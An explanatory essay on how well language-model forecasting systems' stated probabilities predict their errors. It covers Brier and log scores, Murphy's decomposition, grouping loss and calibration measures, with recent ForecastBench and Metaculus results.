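# How well model uncertainty predicts error in automated forecasts

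## What automated forecasting systems produce and how they are scored

Automated forecasting is the use of software to put probabilities on future events. Today's systems run on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and are used for questions that used to go to panels of analysts, such as whether a company will list its shares by March or what a barrel of oil will cost in September. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

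The price gap suggests dividing the work between the system and people. The system forecasts every question. People then rank the questions by how uncertain the system is, accept its confident forecasts, and work on the rest themselves. Researchers call this handover deferral. It can help only if the system is more uncertain on the questions where its forecasts will turn out badly. It also requires that people do better than the system on the questions they take over, which is a separate problem.

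### From a question to a probability

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament for forecasting bots in early 2026. One of its binary (yes-or-no) questions was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15. Each bot received the question, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria and some fine print. A fine-print rule on whether a confidential filing counts could by itself settle such a question. The question is resolved once the outcome is known and Metaculus has recorded it as yes (1) or no (0).

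The bot first needs news, because a model's training data stops before the events in question. Metaculus's in-house bots mostly get a summary from AskNews, a news search service. Outside builders often do more research. According to its builder, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools side by side and takes screenshots of the pages that the resolution rules link to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them and filters the results for relevance and recency. Bots that do more research seem to score better. In Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026), winning bots averaged about 1.7 distinct research sources and the others 1.0, though builders who add a second source may well be more careful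 in other ways.

Next, the model writes out its reasoning. Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own bots. It casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and tells it to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no, and one that ends in yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends with a number from 0 to 100, which is its stated probability.

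A model given the same prompt twice often returns different forecasts, because its text generation is partly random. Most successful builders therefore combine several forecasts. Suppose five runs on the OpenAI question return 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 11.4% and the median is 7%. The median would still be 7% if the highest forecast were 90%. Metaculus takes the median when it pools binary forecasts, and nostreambot, the best-placed open-source entry of the spring season, does so by default. In Cassi's system, another language model reads the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produces the final one.

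Most winning builders then correct the result for biases that showed up on past questions and keep it between a set minimum and maximum. The final output is a single figure. Someone who receives "7%" cannot tell whether all five runs were close to 7% or one of them was at 30%, and that information may be just what a person deciding which forecasts to check would want.

### Four ways to judge a forecast

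The most common measure of error is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a single question as $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the probability and $o$ is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A system's score is the average over its questions, and lower is better.

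The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$ if she says 80%. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.17, and at 100% it is 0.20. Her honest forecast still has an expected error of 0.16, even though she has made no mistake.

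The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$, and a perfect score is zero. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. The log penalty is infinite for a forecast of 1. Metaculus bases its rankings on differences between log scores, which probably explains some of the capping.

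Calibration and discrimination are properties of a whole set of forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if events given 70% happen 70% of the time. They discriminate if events that happen get higher probabilities than events that do not. It is easy to have one without the other. Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
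|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every question | Perfect | None | 0.24 |
| 70% on fifty questions, of which 35 happen; 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 happen | Perfect | Good | 0.15 |
| 60% on every event that happens; 50% on every event that does not | Poor | Perfect | 0.21 |

A builder with enough resolved questions could correct the forecasts in the bottom row by moving every 60% close to 100% and every 50% close to 0%. Winning bots make milder corrections of the same kind. Such corrections can't help the forecaster who says 40% every time, because her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another.

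### Accuracy in late 2026

Two organisations supply most of the public evidence on how AI systems compare with people. One, the Forecasting Research Institute, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates its "dataset" questions from templates, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001).

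By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the leader, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, since it can also result from too few questions. The Institute describes the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

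Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two objections that deserve weight, although Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work. The first is that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. The Institute extrapolates statistically across the two years since then, which it concedes gets less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

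The other objection is that systems can copy the market price, which they are shown on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11 and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that beat the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying is a problem for anyone who wants to use a system's uncertainty, because a system that repeats the price reports only the market's uncertainty.

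Metaculus runs the other main comparison, FutureEval, which grew out of a tournament series that began in 2024. It includes a leaderboard of models given the same fixed prompt and a bot tournament every four months. A team of ten hand-picked professionals, the Pros, forecasts some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. Wilson (2026) published the newest figures on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The table shows how the bot team, usually the ten best bots, scored against the Pros. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The intervals come from Metaculus's synthesis, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, and its analysis of the spring season.

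| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

On a binary question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the eventual outcome 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. That gap had nearly closed by spring 2026. Metaculus did not publish the spring analysis until September, so in July Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the view that Pros led "by a large margin".

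The near-tie applies only to the best bots, however. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. Four of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring.

The bots' most visible success came in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Cup that ended on September 5, 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system alone and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions all resolve within about four months. Together with the FutureEval results, the Cup supports the fairly modest claim that the best systems now forecast about as well as very good people on short-range questions, though nobody has yet shown that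 they do better.

### Why an average does not pick out the bad forecasts

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. The first gives 68% to the correct answer every time, so each forecast scores about 0.10. The second gives 90% to the correct answer on ninety questions, scoring 0.01 on each, and 95% to the wrong answer on the other ten, scoring about 0.90 on each. Its average is also about 0.10, so the two systems would be nearly level on a leaderboard.

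About nine-tenths of the second system's error comes from ten questions, so a reviewer with time to check only ten forecasts could remove that much by finding and fixing those. With the first system, it makes no difference which ten she checks. But the second system was slightly more confident on the ten questions it got wrong, so a reviewer who relied on its stated probabilities would check the wrong forecasts. Average error measures how much error there is, but not where it lies or whether any signal available beforehand would have pointed to it.

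In the spring tournament, the bot team and the Pro team had almost equal average scores, though each did better on particular questions. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed by 2.51 on binary questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns that this pattern may not last because the groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

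An average score also depends on the questions it covers. ForecastBench gives its dataset and market categories equal weight, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and the dataset type. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?", the AI systems of the time did significantly worse, so a user with that sort of question learns little from a leaderboard.

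The outcome of a single forecast cannot show whether the forecast deserved trust. If a system gives an event an 80% chance and the event does not happen, the squared error is 0.64, but even when 80% forecasts are well calibrated, the event fails to happen one time in five. Checking whether the forecasts marked as uncertain had larger errors than the rest therefore requires many forecasts. The most obvious measure of uncertainty is the stated probability, since a well-calibrated forecast of 55% has a much larger expected error than one of 97%.

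## How much error a probability already predicts

Anyone who receives a calibrated probability can calculate its expected Brier score before the question resolves. The expected score is 0.16 for a forecast of 80% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%.

### From a probability to an expected error

The calculation also works for forecasts that are not calibrated. Let $p$ be the stated probability and $q$ the share of those events that happen. The expected Brier score is

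$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q - 2pq + p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

where the last step adds and subtracts $q^2$. The first term depends only on how often the events happen. The second is a penalty for stating a number other than $q$. For a calibrated forecaster $p$ equals $q$, the penalty disappears, and the expected score is $p(1-p)$. This is the forecast's predicted error.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Predicted error |
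|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |

Predicted error depends only on how far a probability is from 50%, so it is the same for 5% and 95%. It changes little near 50%. Moving from 50% to 70% lowers it by 0.04, while moving from 70% to 90% lowers it by 0.12. Stated probabilities therefore do little to rank forecasts between 30% and 70% by error, but they do separate those forecasts from ones near 0% and 100%. If a calibrated system gives 60% on half of its questions and 95% on the other half, the 60% forecasts account for about 83% of its expected error.

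These predicted errors are averages. A single 90% forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81, never 0.09.

### What overconfidence does to the prediction

Now suppose the system still assigns each event a probability of 90%, but only 75% of the events happen. The predicted error is still 0.09, but the actual average is $0.75 \times 0.25 + (0.90-0.75)^2 = 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21$, more than twice as much.

Only 0.0225 of that comes from stating the wrong probability. The rest would remain if the builder corrected every 90% to 75%, because events that happen three times in four are harder to predict than events that happen nine times in ten. The correction would improve accuracy by about a tenth, but it would make the predicted error exactly right.

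Subtracting $p(1-p)$ from the identity gives the error in the predicted score, $(p-q)(2p-1)$. For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.75$, this is $0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.12$. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The same 15 points of overconfidence cause a larger error as forecasts become more extreme, and a reviewer would be likely to leave those forecasts unchecked.

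Overconfidence has to be fairly bad before a confident forecast scores worse than a 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25. For a forecast above 50%, the expected score exceeds 0.25 only if the events happen less often than the halfway point between 50% and the stated probability. That threshold is 70% for events given 90%, and 72.5% for events given 95%. So a moderately overconfident system can still have lower errors on its confident forecasts than on its 50% forecasts, even when its predicted errors are much too low.

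### Murphy's decomposition

Good calibration does not guarantee that forecasts can be ranked by predicted error. A calibrated forecaster who says 40% every time has a predicted error of 0.24 on every question, so a reviewer who wanted to check her twenty worst forecasts might as well pick twenty at random.

In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split a Brier score into parts that separate calibration from this kind of failure. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability in one group. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with stated probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$, and let $\bar q$ be the base rate, the share of all the events that happen. Then

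$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar q)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar q (1-\bar q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time, not a measure of how unsure the forecaster is. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate, and higher is better.

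The overconfident 90% forecasts can serve as one group in a worked example with 100 questions:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happen | Predicted error | Average realised error | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 (25%) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.025 |
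| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.161 | 0.209 | 0.009 | 0.050 |

The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is $0.009 - 0.050 + 0.25 = 0.209$. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms are differences between the scores of actual forecasts. Someone who gave 50% every time would score 0.25. The system would score 0.20 if each of its forecasts were replaced by its group's observed frequency. Resolution is the difference between those two scores, 0.05, and reliability is the 0.009 by which the system's original score exceeds 0.20.

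A reliability term of 0.009 means that miscalibration barely affects accuracy, but it has a larger effect on the predicted errors, which average 0.161 when the realised errors average 0.209. The predicted ranking is also wrong, because $p(1-p)$ rates the 90% forecasts as the safest group when the 25% forecasts have the lower error. The reliability term is small because it squares the 15-point calibration gap, whereas the mistake in the predicted error is directly proportional to the gap.

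Reliability can in principle always be corrected statistically, whereas resolution cannot, according to Zhu and Ebert's material on verifying weather forecasts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a related result, that a correction which never reverses the order of two forecasts leaves discrimination unchanged, apart from ties. Such a correction may still change which forecasts look uncertain. In the example, correcting 90% to 75% keeps those forecasts above 50% and 25%, but they are now as far from 50% as the 25% forecasts are, so the two groups have the same predicted error.

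Sorting questions by predicted error requires some resolution. If resolution is zero, every group has the same frequency, and after correction every question has the same predicted error. Calibrated forecasts must also lie at different distances from 50%, because resolution measures how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones, not large errors from small ones. For example, a calibrated system that gives 90% to fifty questions and 10% to fifty others has a resolution of 0.16, but every forecast has a predicted error of 0.09, so a reviewer can't use predicted error to rank the questions.

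Resolution also depends on how the questions are worded. If someone rewords the fifty questions with 10% forecasts to ask whether the event will fail to happen, all 100 forecasts become 90%. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and resolution from 0.16 to zero, although the forecasts contain the same information and the Brier score stays at 0.09. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out that a base rate has little meaning when a tournament mixes elections, epidemics and stock prices. They suggest averaging the terms over the different ways of labelling the outcomes.

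### Measured terms for language models

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated Murphy's terms for Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They ran the model without web search in five arrangements, such as an average of three independent forecasts or a chain of researcher, analyst and forecaster. Uncertainty was 0.249. Resolution ranged from 0.094 to 0.112 and reliability from 0.013 to 0.026, giving Brier scores between 0.153 and 0.181. The market's prices scored 0.152.

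On these figures the model did far better than a constant forecast and lost little, possibly nothing, to miscalibration. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov sorted the forecasts into ten probability ranges with about ten questions in each, and with so few, observed frequencies differ from the true ones by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all ten ranges would show a reliability of about 0.017 on 100 independent questions from chance alone. Chance also inflates resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes more generally that a decomposition computed from a sample is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn against reading much into the exact values. They also chose questions with market prices spread across the whole range, so a set with more near-certain questions would give different terms.

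Systems can have almost the same Brier score but differ in calibration and discrimination. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with different scoring rules as the reward, and tested them on 965 questions about news events. The copy trained on the log score had a Brier score of 0.1653, and the copy trained on the Brier score had 0.1648. The log-trained copy was better calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, against 5.7 points. The Brier-trained copy discriminated slightly better. Given one event that happened and one that did not, it gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 75% of the time, against 74%. These differences are small, and the researchers found that such differences can change when they repeat the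 training. Still, someone who wanted to predict error with $p(1-p)$ without correction would have reason to prefer the log-trained copy, while someone with enough resolved questions to recalibrate might prefer the Brier-trained one.

The uncertainty term also gives a baseline for these scores. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecast of 27% on every test question, matching the share of training events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186 with reasoning. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, criticize Brier scores for giving too much weight to questions with a high base rate. Forecasting the base rate on every question scores 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when one in twenty does, so a forecaster has far more error to reduce on the first kind of question.

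### Error that better work could remove

Murphy's uncertainty term is the same for every forecaster, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call it irreducible. But forecasters with good enough resolution have a lower error than this term, so it is not the lowest error anyone could reach. Finding that minimum requires looking at individual questions.

Let $p^*$ be the best available probability for a question, the one that a forecaster would give if she used all the available information well. Events with that best probability happen with frequency $p^*$, so the identity applies with $p^*$ in place of $q$:

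$$\text{expected error} = p^*(1-p^*) + (p-p^*)^2$$

The first term is irreducible uncertainty and the second is excess error. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the same split for a whole population by averaging both terms.

The expected error of a 50% forecast can be all irreducible uncertainty or nearly all excess error. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training would let a language model improve on 50%. Here $p^*$ is 0.5, the irreducible uncertainty is 0.25 and the excess error is zero. Now suppose a system gives 50% on whether a small company filed its accounts last month, without checking the public register that has the answer. The best available probability is close to 0 or 1, so there is almost no irreducible uncertainty and nearly all of the 0.25 is excess error. A person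 could remove that excess by checking the register for two minutes.

The difference doesn't show up in the scores. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 for any value of $p^*$, and if the system gives 50% to a thousand coins and a thousand filings, about half of each may well come out yes. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) makes the same point about averages: a Brier score of 0.15 could be close to the best possible, or it could come from poor forecasts on questions with almost no irreducible uncertainty. One outcome per question isn't enough to determine $p^*$ either, which also makes it difficult to train a model to predict uncertainty.

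A good predictor of error may therefore not show where help is useful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the ideal forecaster as one that predicts the irreducible uncertainty, so it would always state $p^*$. Its predicted errors would be exactly right on average and would rank the questions as well as possible, but a person who took over the most uncertain questions could not improve any forecast without finding new information.

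### Available to whom?

The split depends on what counts as available information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, and concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a particular model of the problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) also warns against treating the two kinds as absolute. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), which uses the log score, draws the practical conclusion that a better model with the same information can reduce only the excess part, and lowering the rest requires more information.

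The kind of information available also matters. Researchers often define the reducible part of uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a case where that definition fails. The answer to a question depends on a hidden bit, and every observation from the usual source is a coin flip unrelated to the bit. A forecaster learns nothing about the answer from a million of these observations, but could learn it from a single observation of a different source. The example of the company's accounts is similar. A system that reads another fifty news articles, none of which mentions the filing, will still be at 50%. It would be wrong to conclude from those searches that the uncertainty was irreducible, because the register was available all along.

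For dividing work between a system and people, "available" should probably mean whatever a reviewer could obtain before the forecast is due, with effort and expense she would accept. The same question may then have large excess error for a reviewer who can consult a company's lawyers and none for a reviewer who has only a search engine.

Nobody can observe excess error directly, but an improvement on a fixed set of questions gives a rough lower bound on it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) compares an existing system with a model trained to give probabilities that fit together logically. The existing system's Brier score was 0.1517, and the trained model scored between 0.1369 and 0.1385 in three training runs. Because the questions were the same, roughly 0.014 of the original error must have been excess, give or take sampling error. It is unknown how much of the remaining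 0.137 could also be removed.

Logical inconsistency is also one of the few signs of excess error that a reviewer can see before a question resolves. If a system gives 70% to an event and 50% to its not happening, the probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong. The average excess error of the two forecasts is at least 0.01, whatever the best available probability is. Consistent forecasts can also have excess error. A system that gives 50% to both sides of the company question is consistent, but its excess error is almost the largest a 50% forecast can have.

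### What a calibrated group can hide

Excess error can be large even when calibration is perfect. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two kinds of event are equally common. One kind happens 90% of the time and the other 10%. A system that cannot tell them apart gives every event a 50% probability. Half of the events happen, so the system is calibrated, and its score is 0.25. A system that could tell them apart would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is called grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same probability to questions whose best probabilities differ.

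With $q$ again standing for the frequency among all questions given the same $p$, the average Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{average of } \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{(q-p^*)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{p^*(1-p^*)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Average excess error is the sum of miscalibration and grouping loss. Recalibration removes only the miscalibration, because it treats all forecasts of 50% alike. To reduce grouping loss, the system must detect a difference between questions that received the same forecast. For a fixed set of questions and fixed available information, any reduction in grouping loss raises Murphy's resolution by the same amount. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves more generally that better-informed forecasts have higher resolution under any proper score.

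Grouping loss also hides differences in expected error within a group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated test that gives a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, some of whom certainly have cancer while the others have a risk of 20%. The two subgroups must be equally large for the average to be 60%. The predicted error and the group's average error are both 0.24, but the average is 0.16 for the patients who certainly have cancer and 0.32 for the rest. The stated probability gives no reason to check one patient before another, even though half of them have twice the expected error of the other half. Excess error is 0.16 in both subgroups, so knowing which patients have the larger expected error would not show where a better test would help more.

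*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) found errors of this kind in Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. The researchers asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to the share of correct answers. When they split the people by nationality, the match was still satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Because the study put questions of fact to a weak model, it is little guide to the size of the problem in current forecasting systems. But a forecasting system could easily show a similar pattern, for instance if it found good sources on American elections and poor ones on Indonesian elections but gave 80% just as readily for both.

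As a remedy, Chen and colleagues tested recalibrating each subgroup separately, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. This requires enough resolved questions in every subgroup and knowledge of which subgroups to look at. Measuring grouping loss also depends on how the questions are divided. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate it by dividing the questions that received similar probabilities into regions and comparing how often the events happen in each. This misses differences inside a region, so the estimate is a lower bound. For the birth dates it was only 0.002 out of a Brier score of 0.114, even though the charts by nationality looked so bad. A low estimate may mean that there is little grouping loss, or that the analyst has divided the questions in the wrong way.

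## How to test whether uncertainty ranks errors

Before a reviewer relies on a system's predicted errors, she should compare them with realised errors on resolved questions. The eight forecasts below, ordered from most to least certain, show how the usual measures work, though they are far too few for a real test. The last column gives the average realised error of each forecast and all those above it.

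| Forecast | Event happened? | Predicted error | Realised error | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 15% | No | 0.1275 | 0.0225 | 0.011 |
| 80% | No | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.137 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.129 |
| 40% | No | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.134 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.148 |

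The average predicted error, 0.152, is very close to the average realised error, 0.148. It is less clear whether the predicted errors rank the forecasts correctly. The four most certain forecasts all had small errors, but the fifth had the largest error of the set because it gave an 80% chance to an event that did not happen.

### Calibration and its bins

A good Brier score can hide overconfidence, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, so analysts check calibration separately, usually with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins by probability and, for each bin, plot the share of events that happened against the average forecast. The points lie close to the diagonal if the system is calibrated, but if it is overconfident they lie below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

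Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, calculated it for language models on ForecastBench questions, using ten bins of equal width. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

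Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on how the forecasts are binned. For the eight forecasts, ten bins give an ECE of 0.30. Two bins, one for forecasts below 50% and one for the rest, give 0.10, and a single bin gives 0.075. In the wider bins, forecasts that were too high offset forecasts that were too low. For example, the 80% forecast of an event that didn't happen shares a bin with 50%, 70% and 90% forecasts of events that did.

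Chance inflates ECE in narrow bins, just as it inflates Murphy's reliability term. A perfectly calibrated system would show an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.03 with 1,000. An ECE therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the number of questions and the bins.

A forecaster with a higher ECE may be better at ranking her errors. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since 20% of her front-runners won, but her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. More than 99% of her error comes from the five cardinals she was least sure about. The first forecaster has the same predicted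 error for all 100, so her uncertainty can't rank her errors.

Improving a model's calibration may not improve how well its uncertainty ranks its errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied temperature scaling, a standard correction, to image classifiers. It lowered the classifiers' expected calibration error (ECE) but left their ranking of errors about as far from perfect as before. On yes-or-no forecasts, temperature scaling can't change the order of uncertainty at all, because it divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same number. If it moves 80% to 70%, it also moves 20% to 30%, and the forecasts nearest 50% stay nearest.

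### Correlation with realised error

A rank correlation tests the order directly. The analyst ranks the forecasts by predicted error and again by realised error, then correlates the two sets of ranks. For the eight forecasts the result is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. Only the 80% forecast is far out of place, with the fourth-highest predicted error and the highest realised error. The ordinary correlation, which uses the errors themselves, is only 0.41 because that forecast's realised error is much larger than the others.

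The rank correlation is high partly because a forecast on the right side of 50% necessarily has a larger error the closer it is to 50%. Only forecasts on the wrong side can lower the correlation, so a system that was always on the right side would have a rank correlation of exactly 1, even if it chose its probabilities at random within the correct half of the scale.

The correlation between predicted and actual errors should be compared with what a calibrated system would achieve. If such a system's forecasts were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, its rank correlation would be about 0.75 on a large set of questions and its ordinary correlation about 0.38. Calibrated probabilities with that spread can do no better, so an ordinary correlation of 0.38 is not a poor result, though it might look like one. An analyst can find the equivalent figure for her own questions by simulating outcomes from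 the stated probabilities.

### Spotting forecasts on the wrong side

Many studies of language models test only whether an uncertainty signal separates right answers from wrong ones. They usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for trivia and similar questions.

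A forecast has to count as wrong when it is on the wrong side of 50%. Without the 50% forecast, the example has one wrong forecast and six right ones. The wrong one is more uncertain than four of the six, so the AUC is 0.67. If the analyst treats 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, as Paleka and colleagues do when they define accuracy, the AUC falls to 0.57. If she counts the 50% forecast as wrong, the AUC rises to 0.83. The choice matters less in a large set, but it could still make a system that often answers 50% look much better or worse.

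AUC also doesn't account for the size of the error. Forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as wrong if neither event happens, although their squared errors are 0.26 and 0.98.

### The skill of an uncertainty estimate

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the uncertainty estimate as a forecast in its own right. Let $\hat P$ be the estimated probability that an answer is correct, let $A$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $\mu$ be the share of answers that are correct. The Brier skill score is

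$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat P - A)^2}{\sum (\mu - A)^2}$$

A positive score means that the estimates do better than giving the average accuracy every time.

For a yes-or-no forecast, the obvious estimate of the chance of being on the right side is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so forecasts of 80% and 20% both imply 80%. The squared error of this estimate equals the forecast's Brier score. Without the 50% forecast, the example's squared errors add up to 0.935. Six of the seven remaining forecasts were on the right side, so a constant estimate of 86% would give a total of 0.857. The skill score is therefore −0.09. By this measure the stated probabilities are worse estimates of correctness than the constant, even though their AUC of 0.67 is better than chance.

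AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, whereas the skill score also depends on whether their values are accurate. The skill score's baseline has a slight unfair advantage in a small set, because it uses the average accuracy of these questions, which nobody could have known in advance.

The same formula can test predicted error, with predicted error replacing $\hat P$ and realised error replacing $A$. The score for all eight forecasts is 0.16, so predicted error accounts for about a sixth of the variation in realised error. This is a respectable score, because a calibrated system with evenly spread forecasts would average about 0.14 on a large set.

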